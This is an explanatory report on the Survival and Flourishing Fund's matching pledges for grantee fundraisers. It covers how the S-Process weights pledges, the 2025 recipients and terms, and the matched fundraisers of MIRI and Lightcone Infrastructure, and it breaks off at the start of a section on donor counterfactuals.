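# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges for grantee fundraisers

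## What are SFF's matching pledges, and why were they introduced?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps donors decide which charities and research groups to support, with a focus on humanity's long-term prospects. It describes itself as a "virtual fund". SFF collects the applications and organizes the evaluation, and the donors, whom it calls Funders, pay the grants. In 2024 and 2025 it had one Funder, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who co-founded Skype. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Tallinn.

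SFF mostly recommends ordinary grants, but since 2025 it has also recommended matching pledges. A matching pledge is a Funder's commitment to match the donations an organization raises from other people, at a set rate and up to a maximum. For example, under a $100,000 pledge at a rate of 1x, the Funder gives one dollar for each dollar the organization raises from outside donors before its deadline. The organization receives nothing when SFF announces the pledge. If it then raises $40,000, the Funder adds $40,000. If it raises $100,000 or more, the Funder adds $100,000. A standard grant of the same size would provide $100,000 regardless of how much the organization raised.

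SFF's guide for applicants, *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, describes the pledge as an alternative way to structure some or all of the money that an organization would otherwise get as a standard grant, so it isn't a bonus on top of a grant. Organizations opt in, and in return SFF's procedure gives their applications extra weight. The pledge expresses the Funder's strong intention but is non-binding, and the Funder keeps the final say over each payment.

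### How SFF arrives at a recommendation

SFF calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Evaluators called Recommenders state how valuable the first dollar would be to each applicant and how the value of each further dollar falls. A Recommender might think the first $100,000 for a two-person research group very valuable, because it pays both salaries, and the next $400,000 worth much less. The Funder similarly states how much to defer to each Recommender. Software turns these judgments into recommended amounts, the Recommenders debate and revise their evaluations, and the Funder can make some adjustments at the end.

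SFF reports in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that twelve Recommenders took part in that year's round. Six worked on a main track, three on a freedom track, and three on a fairness track. SFF designed the system to favor projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. A large recommendation can therefore reflect the enthusiasm of only a few Recommenders.

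The S-Process takes months, and some applicants can't wait, so SFF offers them Speculation Grants, described in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. As of February 2025, about 40 people, called Speculators, had a combined budget of roughly $20 million for quick grants, which they could in principle approve within a week of a request. SFF later deducts the quick grant from the amount the round recommends. If an organization got $50,000 early and the round recommends $200,000, it gets $150,000 more; if the round recommends only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing further. An applicant also needs a Speculation Grant to be sure that the round will consider it. Tallinn pays for all of these grants as well.

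### From the 2024 round to the 2026 call

The last round without matching pledges took place in the second half of 2024, with Tallinn as the only Funder. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives an expected total of $19.86 million and lists grants and Speculation Grants but no matching pledges.

SFF then introduced the program alongside its call for 2025 applications. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes the pledges as "starting in 2025", and the 2025 results call the program "new to the 2025" round. The guide for applicants mentions the 2024 round, which predates the program, only to illustrate a rule: since Tallinn was the sole Funder that year, a gift from him would not count as an outside donation.

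In the program's first year, 2025, the matching pledges SFF listed totaled $8.83 million, about a quarter of the $34.33 million it recommended in that round. SFF said the program was continuing in 2026, again with Tallinn as Funder. Applications for the main round closed on April 22, 2026, and SFF expected to announce the main recommendations in September and those of three smaller themed rounds by the end of November.

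### The trouble with one large donor

The case for the program begins with how much SFF's grantees had come to rely on one person. SFF publishes a total for each round. Added up by calendar year they look like this:

| Year | Rounds | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 2 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 34.9 |

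The sums are a little rough because some are for money distributed and others are for money SFF expected to distribute. The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million from a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked SFF to include in its announcement. The 2024 figure includes a $4.1 million round only for hardware-based guarantees for AI.

While the totals grew, the number of Funders fell. Three funders took part in the second round of 2021, according to the *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), and SFF still wrote of "Funders" in the plural for the second round of 2023. By the main round of 2024, only Tallinn was left. The themed rounds of 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, bring new causes to SFF, but SFF planned to fund them with Tallinn's money too.

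The most obvious danger for a grantee is that the donor dies, loses money or changes priorities. But a grantee can also get into trouble while the donor is as generous as ever, because the amounts are hard to predict. SFF planned to give $10–20 million in 2025 and gave about $35 million. In 2024 it planned $5–15 million for the main round and gave almost $20 million. SFF can also use its discretion to give less, and its yearly total fell by more than two fifths from 2023 to 2024 (about a quarter excluding Lightspeed Grants).

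The swings are larger for single organizations. The recommendation for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, fell from $1,083,000 in 2024 to $565,000 in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's fell from $1,621,000 to $772,000. The recommendation for SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, rose from $128,000 to $1.5 million. Some of this may reflect what the organizations asked for or had raised elsewhere, so the figures don't prove that the process is erratic. Still, SFF warns applicants that past funding doesn't guarantee future funding and that the Recommenders change every round. That makes it hard for a charity to rely on SFF funding when it has to sign a lease or hire someone for three years.

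It also cannot count on finding another large donor. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, said in its fundraising appeal for 2026 that many institutions that used to fund it had stopped or had cut their support sharply. It attributed this to political or institutional constraints on their giving and maintained that they still considered its work cost-effective. This is Lightcone's own account, in a text meant to bring in donations, and the passage does not name the funders. The loss of funding left Lightcone expecting to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. If Lightcone is right about the funders' motives, a grantee can lose support even from funders who think its work is good.

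Lightcone's case matters here partly because it concerns funders other than Tallinn. This area has few large donors, and SFF mostly funds one field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown of the 89 organizations in that year's round, puts AI's share at 86%. Other organizations in the field also depend on few donors. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was running on a $36 million grant from one funder, Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. Having several donors helps less if their fortunes rise and fall with the same shares.

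### What SFF hopes the pledges will do

SFF gives five goals for the program in its guide for applicants. They overlap, and they don't all pull in the same direction.

The broadest goal is to diversify the funding landscape for the causes SFF has traditionally supported, so that the field has more donors and losing one does less damage. This differs from the goal of making each grantee more independent, discussed below, because a field could have fifty donors and still consist of organizations that each depend on a single donor.

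SFF also wants a "legible, predictable, and cooperative relationship with other donors". Lightcone describes the underlying problem on the website of Lightcone Commons, its newer grantmaking platform: everyone in nonprofit funding wants to give last, because donors who let others pay first have more left for the things only they care about. Suppose a donor has $20,000 for a research group that Tallinn also likes. If the donor waits, Tallinn may cover the budget, and the $20,000 can go elsewhere. If the donor gives first, Tallinn may give $20,000 less, and the donor has in effect paid for some other project of Tallinn's. So both have a reason to hold back, which leaves the group they both like short of money.

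A published pledge removes some of this guesswork. The donor knows the rate, the maximum and the deadline, and knows that Tallinn's contribution rises with outside gifts until it reaches the maximum. A particular gift may not change what Tallinn pays, though, since other donors might have used up the pledge anyway. The pledge also covers only one round, so the next year's Recommenders could still look at a successful fundraiser and conclude that the organization needs less.

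SFF has also reached other donors by telling them where money is needed. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for, and SFF published a similar list after the 2024 round. A matching pledge, unlike these lists, gives donors a reason to act by a certain date.

This is the point of the third goal, which is to encourage "other donors who want to give more", meaning people already inclined to give who may need a push. SFF argues that a match gives donors a clear and immediate reason to donate and gives the organization a bounded target to announce. It adds that a $100,000 pledge which attracts another $100,000 does more good than a $100,000 standard grant. That is true if the pledge causes the extra donations. If the other $100,000 was coming anyway, the organization would have had the same $200,000 with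 a standard grant, and less paperwork. SFF calls matching an effective way to raise funds but cites no evidence for this.

The goal of deferring to other donors is less familiar from ordinary charity matches, so I'll give an example.

 

With a standard grant, the Recommenders and Tallinn set the amount. With a $100,000 pledge at 1x, they set only the maximum, and Tallinn's payment depends on how much outside donors give. If those donors know the organization well and give only $30,000, Tallinn gives $30,000 too. This makes some sense for a process in which a few enthusiasts can drive a large recommendation, because it gives people with their own money at stake a say in the result. But it conflicts somewhat with the goal of encouraging donations, because the more a match persuades people to give, the less their gifts indicate what they thought of the organization beforehand. The amount raised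 also depends on fundraising skill. A group with a popular blog will find it easier to collect $100,000 than an equally good one that writes confidential briefings for officials.

In its 2025 results and its 2026 call, SFF names only three of the five goals, leaving out deference and the predictable relationship with other donors. Both texts introduce their lists with "include", so SFF may have omitted the other two just to be brief.

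The remaining goal is to increase grantees' "fundraising robustness and independence." To collect on a pledge, an organization has to find donors, explain its work to them and track their gifts, and it keeps those contacts after the pledge expires. The drawback is less certainty. A group with six months of money left would rather have $100,000 now than the chance of $200,000 by next summer, and if its fundraiser fails, it ends up with less than a standard grant of the same size would have provided. SFF reduces this risk by letting applicants request a first portion of their money as a standard grant, followed by the pledge.

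## How does a matching pledge work?

Organizations apply for a matching pledge on the same form as for a standard grant, and the same Recommenders evaluate both. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide, the applicant sets most of the terms: a matching rate, a baseline amount wanted as a standard grant, a target for outside donations and a deadline for raising them. It can also name donors whose gifts the Funder should not match. Because the round takes months, applicants in 2026 had to guess in the spring how much they could raise the following winter, before they knew whether they would get a pledge.

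The rate can be anywhere from 0.25x to 4x. To collect a $100,000 pledge, an organization has to raise $400,000 at 0.25x but only $25,000 at 4x. A lower rate means more fundraising, but it adds more weight to the application in the S-Process. SFF suggests 1x to applicants with no strong reason to pick another rate, and 22 of the 29 organizations that received pledges in 2025 had chosen it.

SFF offers deadlines on the last day of December in the year it announces the pledge, or on the last day of the following March, June or September. An earlier deadline gives donors more reason to hurry but leaves the organization less time to raise money. In 2025, eleven recipients had the September deadline and four had the December one, according to SFF's list of pledges.

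Naming excluded donors makes a pledge harder to claim, but it can give a group a reason to find new donors. For example, a group that receives $200,000 every year from the same foundation could collect a $200,000 pledge at 1x without finding any new donors, unless it chose to exclude the foundation.

### How SFF divides the money

The rate and the target together determine the largest pledge an organization can receive. If M is that maximum, then

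M = matching rate × target for outside donations.

The first S dollars of a recommendation are the baseline standard grant, the next M dollars are a matching pledge, and anything beyond S + M is also a standard grant.

SFF's own example is an imaginary Beta Institute, which asks for a baseline of $35,000, a rate of 2x and a target of $50,000. Its maximum pledge is therefore $100,000. What it gets depends on how much the round recommends:

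| Total recommendation | Standard grant | Matching pledge | Outside donations needed to claim it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

A recommendation of $20,000 is less than Beta's baseline, so there is no pledge. At $100,000, Beta gets its full baseline and the remaining $65,000 as a pledge. At $250,000, the pledge reaches its maximum, and the last $115,000 is added to the baseline as a standard grant.

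Because of this order, a low target is safer than a high one. If Beta had set its target at $10,000, a $250,000 recommendation would have included a pledge of $20,000, with the other $230,000 guaranteed (as far as any SFF recommendation is). With a target of $200,000, the pledge would have been $215,000, and Beta would have had to raise $107,500 to collect all of it. But a low target also brings less extra weight, so the recommendation itself might have been smaller.

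SFF also subtracts any Speculation Grant the applicant has already received, and it reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. It deducts the Speculation Grant from the standard grant first, then deducts any remainder from the pledge. If Beta had already received $20,000 and the round recommends $100,000, its standard grant falls from $35,000 to $15,000 and its pledge stays at $65,000. If Beta had already received $50,000, its standard grant would fall to zero and its pledge would fall by $15,000. A Speculation Grant that arrives after SFF has offered the pledge does not change the pledge.

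The 2025 round was a partial exception to this rule. SFF's results include $0.88 million in previously awarded Speculation Grants that it would pay out only to match outside donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, apparently had to raise outside money to receive its Speculation Grant. SFF listed a $1,392,000 pledge and a $215,000 Speculation Grant for MIRI, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors secured a "full $1.6M match", which is about the sum of the two.

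### How the extra weight works

The extra weight comes from a leverage multiplier, which the software calculates from the Recommenders' curves for the value of each further dollar (their marginal value functions). SFF outlines six steps:

1. The software works out how much each organization would receive if there were no matching.
2. It uses the Recommenders' curves to calculate the value of that money.
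3. It calculates the expected value again with the applicant's matching terms, adding the outside dollars that it attributes to the pledge. This step takes account of the rate, the baseline and the share of the pledge that the organization will probably claim.
4. It divides the result of step 3 by the result of step 2. This is the leverage multiplier. For an organization without a pledge it is 1.
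5. It multiplies each Recommender's curve for the organization by the multiplier.
6. It divides up the money again, using the new curves.

As a simplified example, suppose step 1 gives Beta $100,000, made up of a $35,000 standard grant and a $65,000 pledge. Assume every dollar is equally valuable and Beta will claim the whole pledge. At 2x, Beta has to raise $32,500 to claim it. The total is then $132,500 instead of $100,000, so the multiplier is 1.325. At 0.25x, Beta would have to raise $260,000 to claim the same pledge (and would have needed a target at least that high). The total would be $360,000 and the multiplier 3.6.

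Suppose a Recommender thinks the next dollar would do 10 units of good at Beta and 12 at another applicant. The other applicant would get the dollar without matching, but with a multiplier of 1.325, the software counts Beta's dollar as 13.25 units, so Beta gets it. If the budget is fixed, the other applicant loses that dollar, so an organization that doesn't ask for a pledge might receive less than it would have before the program existed.

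The multipliers in a real round should be lower than 1.325 and 3.6, because both assumptions are too generous. The table below shows the effect of relaxing them one at a time. For the column on falling value, I assume a dollar's value falls in a straight line, from full value for the first dollar to nothing at $200,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from SFF.

| Matching rate | Equal value, pledge fully claimed | Falling value, pledge fully claimed | Equal value, half the pledge claimed |
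|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | 3.60 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1x | 1.65 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 2x | 1.325 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 4x | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.76 |

Diminishing value reduces the benefit of low matching rates the most. At 0.25x, Beta has to raise four times as much as an applicant at 1x but gains little more, because the outside donations take it far past the point where more money is useful. A low rate makes more sense for a large organization that could use the extra money.

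Any unclaimed part of a pledge brings in neither the Funder's money nor anyone else's. If Beta is likely to claim only half of its pledge at 2x, the multiplier therefore drops to 0.84, below that of an applicant who asked for no pledge. SFF describes the multiplier only as a boost and doesn't mention a minimum of 1, so it is unclear whether the software would apply a multiplier below 1. SFF also doesn't explain how it estimates the share that an organization will claim, and in 2025 it had no earlier pledges to base an estimate on.

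A larger baseline also lowers the multiplier. On the generous assumptions, and at 1x, a $100,000 recommendation has a multiplier of 2 with no baseline, 1.65 with a $35,000 baseline, and 1 with a baseline of $100,000 or more, because no pledge is left. So an organization that needs a baseline to be sure of making payroll in January has a weaker position in the round.

The calculation credits the pledge with every outside dollar needed to claim it, even if the donor would have given that dollar anyway.

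### Which gifts count

A gift counts if the organization receives the money after SFF announces the pledge and before the deadline, even if the donor promised it earlier. For example, a donor who promised $50,000 in June can wait for the announcement, transfer the money in October, and have it matched. If the donor pays in August, before the announcement, the gift isn't matched, even if the organization has already applied. This gives applicants a reason to ask supporters to delay gifts for a few months, which could be awkward for a group short of cash.

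Money that arrives after the deadline is not matched, even if the donor promised it beforehand. If a donor pledges $30,000 over three years and pays the first $10,000 by the deadline, only that $10,000 counts.

The gift also has to be money, not equipment or volunteer work, and a genuine donation meant to help the organization with its stated goals. It must come with a way to contact the donor. For example, AI Safety Camp, a remote program in which newcomers work on AI safety projects, asked people who gave through the crowdfunding site Manifund to email a receipt and permission for SFF to contact them. That isn't much work for someone giving $5,000, but someone giving $20 may not bother, and the gift would then go unmatched.

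A donation doesn't count toward the match if the money comes from a Funder of the round, even indirectly. This excludes gifts from Tallinn and from any entity he funds, since he could otherwise end up matching his own money. The rule may be hard to apply because he supports so many organizations in the field, some of which also pass money on to others.

SFF matches gifts from almost any kind of donor, including foundations, companies and very rich individuals, so one $500,000 foundation grant could draw an entire $500,000 pledge at 1x. The donor doesn't have to mention the match or even know about it. SFF verifies that a gift is real, on time and from outside, but it doesn't require evidence that the pledge prompted it.

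### How the organization gets paid

After each quarter, the organization can email SFF copies of the acknowledgments it has sent to its donors. SFF checks the gifts, confirms how much of the total is eligible, and then works with the Funder to send the matching money. The match for a gift received in early October therefore can't arrive before January.

An organization doesn't have to reach its target to be paid, but it must be owed at least $10,000 in matching funds for the quarter. That means raising $40,000 in eligible gifts at a 0.25x match, $10,000 at 1x, $5,000 at 2x, or $2,500 at 4x.

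Small organizations could miss this minimum even if they raise money steadily. A group at 1x that raises $6,000 every quarter would always fall short, despite raising $24,000 over the year. SFF states the threshold by the quarter and gives no rule for combining quarters, so the group might do better to concentrate its fundraising in a single campaign.

After SFF approves a claim, the Funder still has to send the money. In its general FAQ, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) estimates that charities usually receive Speculation Grants within about 20 business days of approval, though due diligence can add one to three months. Matching payments may have similar delays.

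The pledge is non-binding, and SFF warns that some matching grants might not happen if unexpected logistical issues arise or the checks find a problem. It also reserves the right to change the process considerably. A donor who gives because of the match is therefore relying on the Funder's good faith. That may be reasonable, since a Funder who broke such pledges would struggle to persuade anyone to respond to the next one.

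Even when the Funder pays, a separate agreement with the recipient can change the matching rate that donors see. Lightcone Infrastructure applied at a rate of 0.25x, but its appeal offered donors only 12.5 cents on the dollar. Lightcone explains that Tallinn and a company that works with SFF had earlier provided $1.7 million for a settlement with the estate of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. They treated this money as an advance on future donations, and Tallinn expects to withhold half of whatever SFF recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million.

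As a result, $2.6 million in outside donations would bring Lightcone $325,000 instead of $650,000. (The $650,000 equals its listed $500,000 pledge plus its $150,000 Speculation Grant, the same pattern as at MIRI.) The other $325,000 still helps Lightcone, because Tallinn will stop withholding sooner, but it adds nothing to the budget that donors are being asked to fill.

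## Who received pledges, and how much did their fundraisers raise?

Twenty-nine organizations received matching pledges in the 2025 round, about a third of those the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for funding. The table lists them from the largest pledge to the smallest. The amounts, rates and deadlines come from SFF. The last column shows how much outside money an organization needed to claim its whole pledge, calculated by dividing the pledge by the rate.

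| Organization | Pledge | Rate | Deadline | Outside donations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,392,000 | 1x | Dec 31, 2025 | $1,392,000 |
| PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligence) | $994,000 | 1x | June 30, 2026 | $994,000 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | 1x | Mar 31, 2026 | $928,000 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | 0.25x | Sept 30, 2026 | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $696,000 | 0.25x | Sept 30, 2026 | $2,784,000 |
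| AI Futures Project | $500,000 | 1x | June 30, 2026 | $500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | 0.25x | Mar 31, 2026 | $2,000,000 |
| Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) | $428,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $428,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $358,000 | 0.25x | Mar 31, 2026 | $1,432,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | $306,000 | 1.5x | Dec 31, 2025 | $204,000 |
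| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $300,000 | 1x | June 30, 2026 | $300,000 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | 3x | June 30, 2026 | $90,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $239,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $239,000 |
| Timaeus Research | $206,000 | 0.75x | Sept 30, 2026 | $275,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $200,000 | 1x | June 30, 2026 | $200,000 |
| SaferAI | $111,000 | 1x | Dec 31, 2025 | $111,000 |
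| AI Safety Camp | $110,000 | 1x | Mar 31, 2026 | $110,000 |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $100,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $100,000 |
| FABRIC | $75,000 | 1x | June 30, 2026 | $75,000 |
| Live Theory | $70,000 | 1x | Dec 31, 2025 | $70,000 |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | $63,000 | 1x | June 30, 2026 | $63,000 |
| University of Toronto (NLP Group for AI Safety) | $51,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $51,000 |
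| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $50,000 | 1x | Mar 31, 2026 | $50,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $38,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $38,000 |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $36,000 | 1x | Mar 31, 2026 | $36,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $26,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $26,000 |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | $22,000 | 1x | Mar 31, 2026 | $22,000 |
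| RAND Corporation (Technology and Security Policy Center) | $22,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $22,000 |
| Topos Institute | $20,000 | 1x | Sept 30, 2026 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$8,830,000** | | | **about $15.4 million** |

The five largest pledges make up more than half of the $8.83 million. To claim the full amount, the 29 organizations had to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. The four matched at 0.25x (FAR AI, GovAI, Lightcone and the Effective Institutions Project) had to raise about $9.1 million of that, although their pledges made up only a quarter of the total. The other 25 needed $6.3 million to claim $6.6 million. If FAR AI and GovAI raised nothing and the rest raised their full amounts, the total from other donors would be more than a third lower.

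Some of the pledges were small relative to the total recommendation. RAND, a large American think tank, got a pledge of $22,000 out of $1,022,000, and the Topos Institute got $20,000 out of $220,000. This is probably because SFF fills the baseline standard grant first. RAND seems to have asked for a baseline of $1 million and Topos for one of $200,000, and the pledge is whatever the round recommended above that. By contrast, the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, got a pledge of $200,000 out of $783,000. The round figure suggests that the pledge reached the maximum Tarbell had set and that the rest came as a standard grant.

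Twelve organizations took much more risk. For each of them, the pledge and the Speculation Grant add up to the whole recommendation, so the round gave them no further guaranteed money. This group includes MIRI, PIBBSS, Palisade, FAR AI, GovAI and METR, and accounts for $6.1 million of the $8.83 million pledged. FAR AI, for example, had a $200,000 Speculation Grant and would get the other $719,000 only if it raised almost $2.9 million.

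SFF's $10,000 quarterly minimum could also affect the smallest pledges. To collect its full pledge under the rule as written, Topos would have to raise its $20,000 in one quarter or exactly $10,000 in each of two quarters.

The largest pledge also came from very few people. Of the $1,607,000 that the round recommended for MIRI, $1,561,000 came from the freedom track, which had three Recommenders. The other $46,000 came from the main track, whose six Recommenders included MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares. They presumably took no part in judging their own employer, since Lightcone Infrastructure describes SFF as quite strict about recusals. A standard grant would have sent MIRI $1.6 million on the enthusiasm of three people, whereas the pledge required other donors to put in the same amount. The freedom track also supplied almost all of the recommendation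 for PIBBSS.

### Why some organizations advertised a larger match

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, advertised a match of $1.133 million instead of the $928,000 in the table. As with MIRI's $1.6 million match, the difference is a Speculation Grant, in this case $205,000.

These grants seem to be part of the $0.88 million in Speculation Grants that SFF would release only to match outside donations. MIRI (2025) told its donors that it would receive the $1.6 million only if they matched it, which supports this reading. With Lightcone's $150,000, the three organizations account for $570,000 of the $0.88 million, and SFF doesn't say who was pledged the remaining $310,000.

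This raises the money at stake to $9.71 million. It also makes the $15.4 million an underestimate, because MIRI, Palisade and Lightcone needed another $1 million or so in donations to claim the extra amounts. Lightcone, which has to raise four dollars for each dollar of its pledge, needed more than half of that.

### MIRI's fundraiser

MIRI has published the fullest account of a matched fundraiser. The fundraiser, MIRI's first since 2019, ran in December 2025 with a goal of $6 million. MIRI wants to keep two years of spending in reserve, which meant $16 million because it expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. It was on course to end 2025 with $10 million. It hoped to raise $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the match. It also set a stretch goal of $10 million, but only the first $1.6 million of donations would be matched.

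MIRI had little idea how much its fundraiser would raise. Since its last one, it had largely moved from technical research to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence, and it didn't know how many of its old supporters would fund the new work. Cryptocurrency prices had also fallen in late 2025, and MIRI has often raised a lot from donors in that industry when prices were high.

According to MIRI, donors gave $514,853 before December 25 and $1,287,584 from that day to the end of the year, including $582,427 on December 31. On these figures, MIRI was still about $387,000 short of the full match when the last day began, and it finished about $195,000 past it. The pledge expired that night, but some rush was likely even without it, because December 31 was also the last day for American donors to make gifts they could deduct from their 2025 taxes.

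Donors gave $1,802,437 in total, and MIRI secured the full match. Its web page has two slightly different grand totals. The counter at the top shows $3,402,437, which includes a match rounded to $1,600,000. The text has $3,409,437, which fits a match of exactly $1,607,000 and is probably right. Either way, MIRI reached about 57% of its goal. Donors gave about 41% of the $4.4 million that MIRI hoped to get from them.

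It is slightly uncertain how much of the $1.8 million SFF could match. MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in January, and later added checks mailed before the deadline, employers' matching gifts and other money that arrived in early 2026 but belonged to December in its accounts. Under SFF's rules, the organization must receive gifts by the deadline, so some of these additions may not have qualified. The January count was close to the $1,607,000 that MIRI needed, and MIRI reports no trouble with the claim, but its recap still describes the match as money to come.

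In January an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the goal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The match had already been used up, so neither gift was matched. Together they were about seven times what all the donors in the December fundraiser had given, and with them MIRI roughly tripled its reserves. The match was about a tenth of the money MIRI raised that winter.

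### Lightcone's fundraisers before and after the program began

Lightcone Infrastructure held one fundraiser in the winter before the program existed and another during it. In the first, it asked for $3 million. It needed more than usual because it had postponed a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven, its conference venue, and so had two payments to make within twelve months. Lightcone suggested in its appeal that donors ask their employers to match their gifts but mentioned no match from SFF, which fits the program's start in 2025. When the fundraiser closed in January 2025, Lightcone had raised over $2.1 million and expected another $100,000 to $200,000, which was enough to keep going. Additional money from SFF and another grantmaker, the EA Infrastructure Fund, helped it make the postponed payment later that year.

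For 2026 Lightcone needed about $2 million and aimed for $3 million. Because half of its SFF money was withheld to repay Tallinn's advance, it could offer donors a match of only 12.5%, up to $325,000, or about a ninth of the $3 million target. A $1,000 gift would bring Lightcone another $125, while the same gift to MIRI in December could bring another $1,000.

We found no final total for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. Its counter on the donation site Every.org showed $1,457,155 toward a $2 million goal in one reading and $1,458,355 from 69 supporters in another. If all of that money qualified, the match would be about $182,000.

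Lightcone probably raised more than the $1.46 million on the counter, which may leave out gifts made elsewhere. It asked people making large cryptocurrency gifts to contact it directly if they wanted to avoid the site's 1% fee, and it sent British donors to other charities that could pass on their money with a tax deduction. The counter therefore doesn't show that Lightcone did worse with a match than it did the year before, when it raised $2.1 million. Lightcone's own progress bar includes the matching money, which would have to be subtracted before making the comparison. Lightcone does seem to have passed the $1.4 million below which it expected to close.

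### The other recipients

Much less information is available about the other 27 organizations. Palisade had until March 31, 2026, to raise the $1.133 million it needed for its full match. AI Safety Camp had the same deadline to raise $110,000. Modeling Cooperation, a research project on competition and cooperation in AI development, had until September 30 to raise $26,000, or $66,000 if its $40,000 Speculation Grant was also conditional. No final totals were found for these three fundraisers.

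*My 2025 donations so far* (2025), one donor's list, includes gifts that may have counted toward two smaller pledges. It records $100,000 to Lightcone, which SFF matched, along with $50,000 to ACS and $100,000 to a researcher named Sahil for work on "live theory", apparently the project in SFF's table. If the gift to Sahil went to that project and arrived between SFF's announcement and the end of December, it was more than enough to claim Live Theory's entire $70,000 pledge. At 1.5x, the gift to ACS would have drawn $75,000 in matching money, about a quarter of the pledge to ACS. The list doesn't show whether SFF matched either gift, and some of the gifts may have come too early in the year to qualify.

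Every deadline from the 2025 round has passed, although SFF may still be checking claims for gifts received in the summer of 2026. Web searches turned up no total for the matching money Tallinn has paid. MIRI's result and Lightcone's partial one cover about $2.3 million of the $9.71 million in conditional money. It is unclear how much the organizations claimed of the rest, which is more than three quarters of the conditional money.

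The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* confirms that the program continued, and the dates on which SFF expected to announce its 2026 recommendations have passed. The searches also found no pledges from those rounds, but they were not exhaustive, and SFF may have published a list that they missed.

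## Do the matches bring in money and donors that would not have come anyway?

MIRI told its donors that SFF would match the first $1.6 million they gave, dollar for dollar. A supporter who gave $1,000 might reasonably have thought that MIRI would end up with $2,000 more. Whether it did depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether Tallinn keeps the matching money if nobody claims it, whether he would have given MIRI as much through a standard grant, and whether the donors would have given as much without the match.

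### Does Tallinn keep unclaimed money?

The matches probably do bring in money and donors that would not have come anyway. SFF's pledges seem to depend on what other donors give, whereas in some charity matches the large donor pays in full regardless. During MIRI's fundraiser, someone who works part time for SFF wrote in an online discussion that the matching funds were "intended to be counterfactual". Whatever MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn.

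If donors don't draw the full pledge, Tallinn can spend the remaining money on something else or give it to the same organization in a later round. So a donor who draws $1,000 from the pledge mostly moves $1,000 to MIRI from whatever Tallinn would otherwise have done with it. Whether a donor should welcome that depends on whether they think MIRI is better or worse than Tallinn's other grantees.

A gift also brings in no matching money if other people would have filled the pledge anyway, and this is hard to predict. A week before the deadline, most of MIRI's pledge looked likely to go unclaimed, but on the final count donors passed the target by about $195,000. MIRI could have lost any single gift smaller than that and still received the whole match. Its lower January count left almost no margin, so losing a $5,000 gift might have reduced the match. A donor in mid-December who thought there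 was a 50% chance that others would fill the pledge should have expected each dollar to bring in about 50 cents of matching money.

Lightcone's donation counter, by contrast, was far below the $2.6 million needed to claim the full pledge. Unless gifts made elsewhere closed the gap, each extra dollar donated drew another 25 cents from Tallinn, although he planned to withhold half of that to recover his earlier advance.

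### Would Tallinn have given as much without a match?

The same SFF worker guessed that SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI hadn't asked for a match. This is one person's guess about one grantee, though the worker was well placed to make it. The worker expected the gap to change in later rounds, because SFF wants to reward applicants who ask for matches.

If the guess is right, the program hardly changed how much Tallinn was willing to give MIRI. It mainly turned a grant into money that MIRI might not get. Suppose a hypothetical organization could have either a standard grant of $900,000 or a $1 million pledge at 1x. With the grant, donors give $500,000, and the organization has $1.4 million. With the pledge, the match leads donors to give 20% more, for a total of $600,000. Tallinn adds $600,000, and the organization has $1.2 million.

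The match persuaded donors to give $100,000 more, but the organization is $200,000 worse off because Tallinn kept $300,000 that he would otherwise have given it. If he gives that money to other groups in the field, the field gains the donors' extra $100,000. So whether the program brings new money into the field depends almost entirely on how donors respond.

### Would the donors have given as much?

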